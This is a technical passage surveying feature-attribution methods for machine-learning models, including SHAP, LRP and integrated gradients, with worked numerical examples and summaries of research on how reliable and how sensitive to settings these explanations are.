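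| Branch | Product | Real customers? | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Card | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| South | Card | Yes | +1 | +1 |
| West | Mortgage | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| North | Mortgage | No | −1 | +5 |
| South | Mortgage | No | +1 | −5 |
| West | Card | No | 0 | 0 |

KernelSHAP normally fills in a missing feature with values from the background data, regardless of the features it has kept. For a North customer, Model P's Shapley values are −1 for the branch and 0 for the product. Model Q's average output over customers is 0. Adding the branch first raises it to 1, because two thirds of the filled-in products are cards and one third are mortgages ($\tfrac23(-1) + \tfrac13(5) = 1$). Adding the product first leaves the average at 0, and adding the branch then lowers it to −1. The branch's two effects, +1 and −1, average to 0, so in Model Q the branch's Shapley value is 0 and the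 product's is −1.

The branch also gets 0 for South and West customers, so it seems irrelevant in Model Q. Yet North and South customers have the same product, and only the branch distinguishes them.

In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a function that clearly varies with a feature whose SHAP values are 0 at every data point. The data points lie on a ring, and they chose the function's values off the ring to produce this result. Scientists often average each feature's absolute SHAP values over a dataset and discard the features with low averages, so they can discard a feature that affects the function's output. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite Slack and colleagues (2020), who used the influence of values off the data to make an unfair model look fair.

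Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately, so that every combination of values can occur, and then average the SHAP values computed on the shuffled data. In the bank example, the branch's average in Model Q rises from 0 to 2/3. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's SHAP value is 0 for every combination that shuffling can produce, the model's output doesn't depend on that feature for any of those combinations. For a model with $d$ features and outputs between 0 and 1, they also prove that if the feature's average is at most $\epsilon$, some function that ignores the feature approximates the model with a mean squared error below $d^2\epsilon$.

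This bound can be loose. With 10 features and an average of 0.001, it is 0.1. With 20 features and the same average, it is 0.4, which is useless because always predicting 0.5 gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25. The error is also averaged over shuffled data, so it could be larger for real cases. A similar result, with an extra error term, holds for KernelSHAP regardless of how well it approximates the true Shapley values. The researchers say better methods exist for choosing which features to drop, and they offer the shuffle as a correction for people who already use SHAP to choose them.

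Shuffling doesn't make the explanations of P and Q the same. The branch's average is 2/3 in both models, but the product's is 0 in P and 8/9 in Q. This difference is a useful warning if the North branch starts to offer mortgages, because the models' predictions would then differ sharply. If the bank only cares about its current customers, the difference is irrelevant. The bank could then fill in missing features only from customers who share the known ones, which is how Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP values. For a North customer, both models would get −1 for the branch and 0 for the product. But this kind of sampling is difficult with many features, so most people use the version that mixes them freely.

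### Do exact SHAP scores show which features matter?

Marques-Silva and Huang object to SHAP even when every combination of feature values is possible and the calculation is exact. The smallest example, in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), is a model with two features that can each be 0 or 1, where all four combinations are equally likely. If $x_1 = 1$, the output is 1 regardless of $x_2$. If $x_1 = 0$, the output is 1.5 when $x_2 = 1$ and −0.5 when $x_2 = 0$.

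At the input $(1,1)$, changing $x_1$ alone changes the output, while changing $x_2$ alone does not. But the SHAP scores are 0 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$. The average output is 0.75. Adding $x_1$ first raises it to 1. Adding $x_2$ first raises it to 1.25, and then adding $x_1$ lowers it to 1. The two effects of $x_1$, +0.25 and −0.25, average to 0.

The critics judge SHAP scores by logical relevance. Fixing the values of certain sets of features guarantees a prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set that would lose this guarantee if any feature were removed from it. The critics call SHAP scores misleading when a relevant feature gets a score of 0 or an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score.

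In *Explainability is Not a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2024) checked every non-constant yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no features. The most common of the problems they looked for occurred in over 99% of the functions. The extreme case, in which every relevant feature gets 0 and every irrelevant feature gets a nonzero value, occurred in none of them, though it does occur in the two-feature example. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists misleading importance for certain model structures among the limitations of Shapley values.

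SHAP and logical relevance measure different things. A SHAP score of 0.25 for $x_2$ correctly describes how learning the value of $x_2$ moves the expected output, averaged over both orders. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, support logical relevance by showing that the smallest set of changes that alters a prediction never includes an irrelevant feature. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change, so they have good reason to prefer logical relevance. Although the result doesn't show that SHAP is wrong about the quantity it defines, it does show that people shouldn't read a score of 0 as "this feature doesn't matter", though many do.

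*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* defends such methods in general on more practical grounds, arguing that a scenario in which a method misleads people doesn't prove that it does more harm than good. It also notes that SHAP values match the slopes of linear models and the curves of additive ones, and reports that different explanation methods usually gave a coherent picture in practice. This is reassuring for models without interactions, but the critics' examples all involve interactions, which are a common reason for choosing a complicated model.

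Another example from *Explainability is Not a Game* bears directly on comparing models. Two decision trees predict how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. Both predict 1 for every honors student. For other students, both predict 0 unless the student's field is arts. The first tree then predicts 7 for urban students and 4 for the rest, and the second predicts 3 and 2. The student in question is an urban honors student in the sciences:

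| | First tree | Second tree |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1 | 1 |
| Average output | 1.42 | 0.92 |
| SHAP score, honors | 0 | 0.28 |
| SHAP score, urban | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| SHAP score, field | −0.50 | −0.22 |

Honors status goes from least to most important, although the trees treat all honors students identically. Part of the reason, which Marques-Silva and Huang call inscrutable, is visible in the averages. A prediction of 1 is below average for the first tree and above average for the second, so the scores must add up to a decrease in one case and an increase in the other. Using the same model-agnostic explainer on both models doesn't guarantee that the results have the same meaning, because SHAP measures each model's prediction against that model's own average.

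The critics would keep the Shapley formula but redefine $v(S)$ as 1 if the features in $S$ guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. Honors status then gets 1 in both trees and the other features get 0, so the two explanations agree. This version also works when the outputs are categories that have no meaningful average. For numerical outputs, someone has to decide how small a change counts as no change.

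The new scores are hard to calculate exactly because, according to *Shapley Revisited* (2025), counting the minimal sets of each size is intractable for almost any interesting class of models. Létoffé and colleagues therefore estimate the scores with nuSHAP, which for complex models checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs. They compared its feature rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, average agreement was 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers but about 0 for images of handwritten digits. The two definitions can therefore pick out very different features in practice, though the comparison can't show which set is more useful.

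The new scores also depend on which inputs count as possible. For a North customer, the branch alone guarantees Model P's output, so the branch scores 1 and the product scores 0. In Model Q, a North customer with a mortgage would get +5 instead of −1, so both features are needed to guarantee the output and each scores 1/2. No real North customer has a mortgage, so if the check covers only real customers, the branch is enough in both models and their explanations are the same.

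## Can tracing relevance back to the input make models comparable?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which dates from 2015, starts from a model's prediction score and passes it back through the model, one layer at a time, to the words or pixels of the input. The amount that reaches each word or pixel is its relevance. LRP needs only the model's computation on the original input, whereas LIME and KernelSHAP alter the input. Because LRP works for several kinds of model, it can describe models with completely different internal features in terms of the same words or pixels.

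### Passing relevance back

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by weights and adds up the products, and many units then replace a negative total with zero. If unit $i$ has the value $x_i$ and its connection to a later unit $j$ has the weight $w_{ij}$, it contributes $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ to that unit. LRP divides the later unit's relevance $R_j$ among the earlier units in proportion to their contributions, and each earlier unit adds up what it receives:

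$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij}$$

The total relevance therefore stays constant from layer to layer, and the relevance scores of the input features add up to the prediction score. For the model $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(1, 2)$, the relevance scores equal the features' contributions, 3 and 2.

This rule is unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If they are 100 and −99, a relevance of 1 turns into 100 and −99. The epsilon rule dampens this by moving the denominator away from zero:

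$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} R_j$$

With $\epsilon = 1$, the same relevance turns into 50 and −49.5. But some relevance disappears. For $f$, $\epsilon = 1$ gives 2.50 and 1.67, which add up to 4.17 instead of 5.

The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_i = \alpha \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} R_j \;-\; \beta \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-} R_j$$

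Here $z_{ij}^+$ and $z_{ij}^-$ are the positive and negative parts of a contribution, and $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ are their sums. If $\alpha - \beta = 1$, the total stays constant as long as both kinds of contribution are present. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 5, and its two inputs contribute 6 and −1. The rules divide the 5 as follows:

| Rule | Input contributing 6 | Input contributing −1 |
|---|---|---|
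| Epsilon rule, $\epsilon = 0$ | 6 | −1 |
| Epsilon rule, $\epsilon = 1$ | 5 | −0.83 |
| Alpha-beta rule, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 5 | 0 |
| Alpha-beta rule, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 10 | −5 |

With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the negative inputs would share −5 even if their contributions were tiny. The rule therefore partly determines how much evidence against a prediction a reader sees.

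### Comparing two image classifiers

LRP also works for support vector machines. The simplest kind multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products and a constant $b$. Its relevance scores are

$$R_i = w_i x_i + \frac{b}{D}$$

where $D$ is the number of features that share the constant. If the machine uses a kernel whose features one can write out, each similarity score is a sum over those features, so one can regroup the whole prediction by feature and proceed as before.

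*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) uses LRP to compare a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image model. The older model takes small patches from each photograph, 69,000 on average, compares them with typical patches from the training data and summarizes the deviations in a list of more than 300,000 numbers. A support vector machine then uses the list to classify the photograph. Nobody could make sense of an explanation in terms of those numbers, but LRP can pass their relevance back to the patches and then to the pixels.

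Both models had to recognize 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The researchers scored them by average precision, which is high when a model ranks photographs that contain the object above those that don't. The two seemed about equally good at recognizing horses, with the Fisher vector model scoring 80.45% and the network 81.60%.

In the heatmaps, the network's relevance was on the horse and its rider, while almost all of the Fisher vector model's was on a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, report that about a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. When they removed the tag from a photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer recognized the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added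 the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector model classified the car as a horse.

These edits are better evidence than the heatmaps because they test the models' behavior directly. But the heatmaps showed the researchers what to edit. The collection had been widely used for years, and nobody had noticed the tags.

For boats, the scores were 70.88% and 77.20%. The network's relevance was mostly on the boat, and the Fisher vector model's mostly on the water below it. Given a photograph of a shipwreck on land, the network still found evidence for a boat in the outline of the wreck, while the Fisher vector model predicted an airplane.

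To measure this difference across many photographs, Bach and colleagues compared the relevance outside and inside the box that human annotators had drawn around each object:

$$\mu = \frac{\text{average relevance per pixel outside the box}}{\text{average relevance per pixel inside the box}}$$

Only positive relevance counts toward the ratio $\mu$. If the box covers half the photograph and contains 80% of the positive relevance, $\mu$ is 0.25. The ratio was generally higher for the Fisher vector model, especially for boats and airplanes, which usually appear against water and sky.

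The ratio measures where the relevance is, but not what the model detects there. For sheep, the Fisher vector model had a low ratio, but its heatmaps suggested that it relied on the texture of the wool rather than the animal's shape. The network's relevance followed the sheep's outline, and the network scored much higher (74.04% against 49.58%). Boxes also contain some background, particularly around a slim object at an angle, such as an airplane taking off.

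### Did the propagation rules affect the result?

The two models got different rules. According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, the network got the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ in every layer. The Fisher vector model got the plain proportional rule for its support vector machine, the epsilon rule for the step from the list of numbers to the patches, and a "flat" rule that spreads each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels. Bach and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 100. This doesn't keep the total relevance constant, but they found that it gave the best heatmaps, judged by how fast the prediction score fell when they replaced the most relevant patches.

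The flat rule makes the Fisher vector heatmaps blurrier. If a patch lies across the edge of a box, the pixels outside get the same relevance as those inside, even if the model responded only to the object. This could raise the ratio for the Fisher vector model, particularly for small objects. One could check by blurring the network's heatmaps to the same degree before calculating its ratio. The findings about the tag and the shipwreck don't have this problem, because changes to the photographs confirmed what the heatmaps suggested.

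The comparison also doesn't show that neural networks in general rely less on background. This network had already trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection with several horse-like categories, while the Fisher vector model trained only on the PASCAL photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues give this earlier training as one reason for the difference.

The network also had a flaw, which people had missed when they looked through its heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it by shrinking the heatmaps to a common size and having a program group similar ones. One group of airplane photographs had relevance at the image borders. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating their edge pixels, and for airplanes the padding was usually plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. Yet by the outside-inside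 ratio, airplanes were among the classes for which the network used the least context. An average over a class can hide a shortcut that a model uses for only some of the images.

### Comparing two text classifiers

*What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) compared two models that sort posts from online discussion groups into 20 topics, such as space, medicine and computer graphics. One was a support vector machine with a feature for each of 70,631 words, based on how often the word occurred. The other was a convolutional neural network, which represents words as embeddings and detects patterns in neighboring words. On 7,532 test posts, the support vector machine had an accuracy of 80.10% and the neural network 80.19%.

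For the network, LRP gives a relevance score to each of the 300 numbers in a word's embedding, and the sum of these scores is the word's score. Both explanations then assign scores to words, but the support vector machine's has one score for all occurrences of a word in a post, while the network's has a separate score for each occurrence.

The support vector machine's most relevant words for the space topic included the names "pat", "henry" and "nicho". In the training data, 79.1% of the occurrences of "henry" were in posts about space, so the name helps predict the topic even though it has nothing to do with space. The network's top words included "spacecraft", "orbit" and "NASA". Unlike the support vector machine, the network could also give relevance to words that never appeared in the training posts, such as "weightlessness", because their embeddings resemble those of words that did.

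Arras and colleagues also wanted to measure which model had better explanations. A common test deletes words in order of relevance and tracks how fast the predictions get worse. Arras and colleagues used this test to compare explainers on the same network, but rejected it for comparing models because deleting a word from a list of counts has a different effect from setting an embedding to zero, and some models are more sensitive to missing words. Normalizing the scores might reduce this problem, but they instead proposed a measure that doesn't involve deletion, the explanatory power index.

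To calculate the index, they first used LRP to explain the class that the model predicted for each post. They then combined the relevance scores into one vector per post. For the support vector machine, this is simply the list of word relevance scores. For the network, it is a sum of the post's word embeddings, weighted by relevance:

$$d_i = \sum_t R_t\, x_{i,t} \qquad \text{or} \qquad d_i = \sum_t R_{i,t}\, x_{i,t}$$

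Here $x_{i,t}$ is the $i$-th number in the embedding of the $t$-th word. The left version uses one relevance score per word, and the right version uses one for each number in the embedding. The researchers scaled every vector to the same length and randomly split the posts in half. They classified each post in one half by a vote among the most similar posts in the other half, whose topics were known. They averaged the accuracy over ten random splits, tried different numbers of voting posts, and reported the best result as the index.

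The network scored 0.8076 and the support vector machine 0.7978, a difference of less than one percentage point that was statistically significant only at the 0.10 level. Arras and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the network is more explainable and easier for humans to understand.

The two sets of vectors also lie in different spaces, one with 300 dimensions and the other with 70,631. How easily a vote can sort the posts depends on the space as well as on the relevance scores. The study includes a useful check, because it also reports results for vectors built without any relevance scores:

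| How the words are weighted | Vectors of word embeddings | Vectors of vocabulary words |
|---|---|---|
| All equally | 0.6208 | 0.6669 |
| More weight for rarer words | 0.6816 | 0.7592 |
| LRP, one score per word | 0.7847 | 0.7978 |
| LRP, one score per embedding number | 0.8076 | — |

With equal weights, the embeddings do worse than the vocabulary words, so they don't give the network an advantage by themselves. With one relevance score per word, which is what a person sees in a heatmap, the support vector machine is still ahead on the index by 1.3 percentage points. The network takes the lead only when every number in an embedding has its own score, which has no equivalent for the support vector machine.

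Compared with equal weights, word-level relevance raises the network's result by 16.4 points and the support vector machine's by 13.1. The network's larger gain may not mean that its relevance scores are better, because it starts lower and has more room to improve. A fairer test would weight the same embeddings with each model's word scores in turn, so that only the relevance differed.

The index may also partly measure which class the model predicted, rather than the quality of its explanations. Each relevance score refers to the predicted class, so posts with the same prediction are likely to have similar vectors, and the vote may partly recover that prediction. This would explain why both indices are close to the models' accuracies. The index also involves no human readers, so it is at best indirect evidence about what people understand.

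### One function, two explanations

LRP depends on how a model calculates its output. A network can calculate $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ in one layer, or it can first calculate $u = x_1 + x_2$ and $v = x_1 - x_2$ and then output $2u + v$. At the input $(1, 2)$, $u$ is 3 and $v$ is −1, and they contribute 6 and −1 to the output of 5. With $\epsilon = 1$, $u$ gets a relevance of 5 and $v$ gets −0.83, as in the earlier table. Passing these back gives

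$$R_1 = \tfrac{1}{4}(5) + \tfrac{1}{-2}(-0.83) = 1.67, \qquad R_2 = \tfrac{2}{4}(5) + \tfrac{-2}{-2}(-0.83) = 1.67.$$

In the one-layer version, the relevance is 2.50 for $x_1$ and 1.67 for $x_2$. The other network gives the same output for every input, but assigns the two features equal relevance.

With $\epsilon = 0$, the one-layer and two-layer versions both give the features relevances of 3 and 2, but switching to another rule can make the disagreement worse. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the one-layer version still gives 3 and 2, but the two-layer version gives 1.67 and 3.33, which reverses the order of the features.

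Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs must have identical attributions, a requirement they call implementation invariance. They reason that an attribution assigns credit for the output to the features, and that this definition doesn't refer to the internal calculation. They also point out that training could arrive at either of two sets of weights for the same function, depending on the random starting point, and that this shouldn't change the explanation.

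Slopes meet the requirement because, by the chain rule of calculus, multiplying them backward through a network gives the slope of the whole function, whatever the intermediate steps. LRP replaces slopes with ratios of finite amounts, for which no such rule holds in general. Integrated gradients, the explainer that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in the same paper, uses only slopes, so it meets the requirement. Exact Shapley values also meet it, because they depend only on inputs and outputs.

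Defenders of LRP reply that the calculation is part of what they want to explain. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, a 2022 paper, describes LRP as explaining the messages that pass through a network, which depend on the network's structure by design. Structure can matter, for example, to an engineer who plans to modify or retrain a network and may need to know which internal parts it uses, even if another network would currently give the same outputs.

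This defense works better for the relevance of internal parts than for the relevance of input features. In the example, a reader can learn something about the calculation from the scores of 5 for $u$ and −0.83 for $v$, but can't tell from the final scores of 1.67 and 1.67 that $u$ and $v$ exist. A faithful account of every step isn't enough either. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that a complete record of a network's calculation is always available but is usually too long and unilluminating to be a good explanation.

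A network's structure can also make relevance scores badly misleading. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes an image network in which some regions of the image have no connection to the output being explained. The researchers inserted a layer with two units whose contributions cancel exactly, so the network's outputs stayed the same. A version of LRP that follows only positive contributions then assigned nearly all the relevance to the disconnected regions, because it followed one of the two units and ignored the other.

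One remedy is canonization, which means rewriting a network in a standard form before applying LRP. Many image networks have a layer that only rescales the previous layer's output, and canonization merges the two. Merging the two layers of the example gives $3x_1 + x_2$ again, so both versions get 2.50 and 1.67. But this only helps with redundancies that someone knows how to remove, and a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier have no obvious standard form in common.

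If a supplier reorganized the bank's credit model without changing any applicant's score, LRP could still produce different explanations for those scores. To find out whether its decisions depend on different information, the bank should use an invariant explainer, or at least check any difference in LRP's explanations by changing the inputs.

### Transformers

Current language models are mostly transformers, which made LRP harder to apply. A transformer's attention step calculates how much weight each token should give to the others, then multiplies these weights by numbers called values, which are also calculated from the tokens. Both factors depend on the input, so it isn't clear how to divide the relevance of their product between them. *AttnLRP* (2024) introduced rules that much later work uses, including one that gives half the relevance to each factor. An older variant, CP-LRP, treats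 the attention weights as constants and gives all the relevance to the values.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the equal split breaks implementation invariance. In its example, the product $x_1x_2x_3$ is 24 at the input $(2, 3, 4)$. A model that first multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ assigns the three features relevance scores of 6, 6 and 12, while one that first multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ assigns them 12, 6 and 6. The researchers also built two small attention networks for recognizing handwritten digits, with the same weights and outputs but a different order of multiplication. The correlation between the two networks' AttnLRP scores was only 0.79.

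Integrated gradients gave identical explanations for the two digit networks, but those explanations were not obviously better. You et al. compared each method with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one feature is removed. The correlation was −0.37 for integrated gradients and close to zero for AttnLRP. So even when invariance ensures that two equal models get the same explanation, that explanation can poorly predict the effect of removing a feature.

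For BERT, a widely used language model, which of the two LRP variants did better depended on the test. On short movie reviews, CP-LRP had a correlation of 0.52 with leave-one-out scores, against 0.22 for AttnLRP. But AttnLRP did slightly better on a test that removes many words in order of relevance. On longer reviews, the correlations were almost equal. Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard. For $x_1x_2x_3$, it gives each feature the full score of 24, because removing any one of them reduces the product to zero, whereas LRP divides the score among the features.

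Other recent work tries to make LRP more complete or easier to use. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that the rules for transformers have neglected the position of each token. Existing software also needs special code for each model design, which makes models harder to compare in practice. The AttnLRP software, for example, supports only a short list of model types and needs a modified copy of each one. In *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), Lee and Millan Arias instead wrote rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, that make up almost any network. Their program covered 99.92% of the operations in 15 designs, including speech and image models, without model-specific code.

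They call their method model-agnostic, but it still uses a model's internal calculations. It helps with comparisons because it applies the same rule to the same operation in every model, which the study of horses and boats did not do. Its explanations still depend on the order of operations, since two networks can compute the same function by combining the same basic operations differently.

Researchers also use LRP for more than showing people heatmaps. *CRANE* (2026) uses it to find the units in a multilingual model that matter most for a particular language, and *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies the AttnLRP rules while a model is running to reduce false statements about images. Relevance depends on the model's structure, but this is less of a drawback when studying or steering one model than when comparing several.

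## How much do the choice of method and its settings change the explanation?

Changing LRP's propagation rules can change an explanation even when the model stays the same. Other explainers also have settings with this effect, and the simplest is the baseline. For the model $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(1, 2)$, moving the baseline from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$ changes the contributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ from 3 and 2 to 0 and 2. The feature that contributed most, $x_1$, now contributes nothing because it has the same value in the input and the baseline.

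If $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is savings, the baseline $(0, 0)$ compares the applicant with someone who has neither, while $(1, 0)$ compares them with someone who has the same income but no savings. Both comparisons are legitimate. A rejected applicant may want to know how they differ from people the bank approved, while an auditor may prefer a comparison with all applicants.

SHAP usually takes its baseline from a set of background data. Suppose the bank's old and new models both compute $f$, but the bank uses last year's customers as background data for the old model and this year's, whose average income is 0.5 higher, for the new one. Each applicant's income contribution is then $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$ lower under the new model, even though the two models are identical.

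Replacing the background data with their average saves time, but it can also change the explanation. Suppose a model outputs $x^2$, the input is 1, and the two background inputs are −2 and 2. Their average is 0, where the output is 0, so $x$ contributes $1 - 0 = 1$. With both background inputs, the average output is 4, so $x$ contributes $1 - 4 = -3$.

### Filling in missing features

When features are correlated, it also matters whether an explainer fills in the missing ones independently of the features it has kept or conditionally on them. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ both average 0 and vary equally, and have a correlation of $\rho$, so that someone with a given $x_2$ has an expected $x_1$ of $\rho x_2$, and vice versa. Independent filling gives the familiar contributions of 3 and 2 at $(1, 2)$. With conditional filling, the expected outputs are

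$$v(\{1\}) = 3 + \rho, \qquad v(\{2\}) = 2 + 6\rho, \qquad v(\{1,2\}) = 5$$

and the Shapley values are

$$\phi_1 = 3 - 2.5\rho, \qquad \phi_2 = 2 + 2.5\rho.$$

When $x_2$ is high, $x_1$ is likely to be high too, so $x_2$ gets some of the credit for $x_1$'s effect in the model. Any correlation above 0.2 makes $x_2$ the top feature. At a correlation of 0.5, $x_1$ contributes 1.75 and $x_2$ contributes 3.25.

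An engineer who wants to predict what will happen if a data feed fails needs independent filling, which changes one column and leaves the others unchanged. An auditor who suspects that a model uses postcodes as a stand-in for race may want conditional filling, because it can give race a contribution even if race is not one of the model's inputs.

That is a defect for other purposes. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two 2020 papers, by Merrick and Taly and by Janzing and colleagues, which show that conditional SHAP can give large attributions to completely irrelevant features. Independent filling has the opposite weakness, since it depends on the model's outputs for combinations that may never occur, such as the North branch's mortgages.

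### Neighborhoods, samples and paths

LIME's kernel width determines how much the fitted model $g$ has to match the complex model far from the original input. The invented outputs for "This is not bad" show the effect. They were 0.9 for the full sentence, 0.4 without "bad", 0.1 without "not" and 0.5 without both. Only the weights of these four variations change in the following table:

| Kernel | Weight with one word deleted | Weight with both deleted | Result for "not" | Result for "bad" |
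|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely narrow | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Narrow | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| As before | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Extremely wide | 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

With an extremely narrow kernel, each word's score is the effect of deleting that word from the full sentence. Deleting "bad" lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.4, so its score is 0.5. An extremely wide kernel gives equal weight to the effect of "bad" when "not" is absent, which is −0.4, so the score becomes the average of the two effects, 0.05. The apparent importance of "bad" therefore varies tenfold with the kernel width, a setting that many readers of the explanation will never see.

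The number of samples changes how noisy an explainer's estimate is, but not the quantity it estimates. Halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. For $g = x_1 + 2x_1x_2$ at $(1, 2)$, the Shapley values of 3 and 2 are averages over the two possible orders of the features. An explainer that estimates them from random orders will wrongly rank $x_2$ first in about 17% of runs with 10 orders and 0.6% of runs with 100.

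Real models have many more features, often with similar contributions, so the noise can matter more. In the loan example of Hwang and colleagues, rerunning SHAP replaced all three top features. When a model has few features, KernelSHAP can avoid the noise by going through every subset. A model with seven features has only $2^7 = 128$ subsets.

Sensitivity to the input is separate from sampling noise. In *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026) study how much SHAP values differ between a person and similar people. For each person in four tabular datasets, they use a program to generate plausible altered versions, pool the results from several random seeds and keep the nearest ones. They hold the background data fixed and measure how much each feature's attribution changes, for models including logistic regression, neural networks and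 boosted trees. They warn that small, realistic changes to the input can cause large shifts in the attributions.

A large shift in the attributions may come from the model rather than the explainer. SHAP values have to add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output, so if a small change in the input changes the prediction a lot, the attributions must change too. Large shifts are more worrying when the prediction stays about the same, although even then the model may have started to rely on different features.

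Integrated gradients needs no random samples, but it does need a path from the baseline to the input. With the usual straight line, feature $j$ contributes

$$(x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(b + t(x - b)\bigr)\,dt$$

where $b$ is the baseline and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For $g$, the straight line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 2)$ gives 3 and 2. A path that first changes $x_1$ and then $x_2$ gives 1 and 4, and one that changes $x_2$ first gives 0 to $x_2$ and 5 to $x_1$. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, note that the method's designers preferred the straight line for its simplicity and symmetry. They suggest trying paths through more realistic inputs.

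The factor $(x_j - b_j)$ makes the baseline especially important for images. If the baseline is a black image, every black pixel gets an attribution of 0, even if the model recognizes a black cat by its fur.

### Heatmaps of images

An early systematic study of explainer settings is Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*. It used 1,735 photographs and four image classifiers. Two were the standard networks GoogLeNet and ResNet, and the other two were "robust" versions of them, trained to ignore small, deliberately misleading changes to pixels. The researchers changed one setting at a time and compared the heatmaps using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images:

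| Explainer and change | GoogLeNet | ResNet | Robust GoogLeNet | Robust ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, new random seed | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| SmoothGrad, 100 to 800 samples instead of 50 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Occlusion, patch of 5 to 53 pixels instead of 29 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Occlusion, patch of 52 or 54 pixels instead of 53 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

SmoothGrad averages the model's gradients over many noisy copies of an image, while occlusion slides a gray square across the image and records how much the prediction changes at each position. The resulting occlusion heatmap depends on the size of the square. In a test with pictures of a tennis ball 84 pixels wide, squares of up to 29 pixels produced blank heatmaps because the network still recognized the ball with a small part covered. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, large squares highlighted an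 area bigger than the ball.

Changes in the heatmaps also affected how accurately they located the main object in a photograph. For ResNet, LIME's localization error averaged 0.30, and the error for a single photograph typically varied by 0.16 between random seeds. This instability is easy to miss because published results usually report averages over a whole dataset, where random variation largely cancels out.

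Changing the number of image regions affects LIME's heatmaps more systematically than changing the random seed does. Bansal and colleagues scored each heatmap by adding its highest-rated pixels to a blank image and tracking how quickly the network recognized the object. The average score across the dataset varied 130 times as much when they changed the number of regions as when they changed the seed.

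Settings can also make the explanations of two different models look alike. ResNet's plain slopes form a noisy heatmap, while those of its robust version show the outlines of objects. Increasing the number of samples in SmoothGrad made the ordinary ResNet's heatmaps up to 1.4 times as similar to the robust network's plain slopes. A user could conclude that the networks work in similar ways, although their accuracies on the full dataset were 76% and 56%. The same setting can also add different amounts of noise to different models, as the SmoothGrad row of the table shows. Using identical settings for two models is sensible, but it doesn't make their explanations equally reliable.

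More recent work shows that LRP's propagation rules matter just as much. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, trained networks to detect two kinds of damage in photographs of barley grains, with about 96% accuracy. They ranked 13 explainers, plus an average of them, on a combination of 24 measures, including faithfulness and agreement with an annotator's markings. For grains with missing skin, two versions of LRP that used different rules on the same network came first and second to last.

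### Summarizing many explanations

People often want one ranking of features for a whole model rather than thousands of separate explanations. The SHAP software provides one by ranking features by their average absolute SHAP values. All ten developers in a preliminary study reported in *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) used such rankings.

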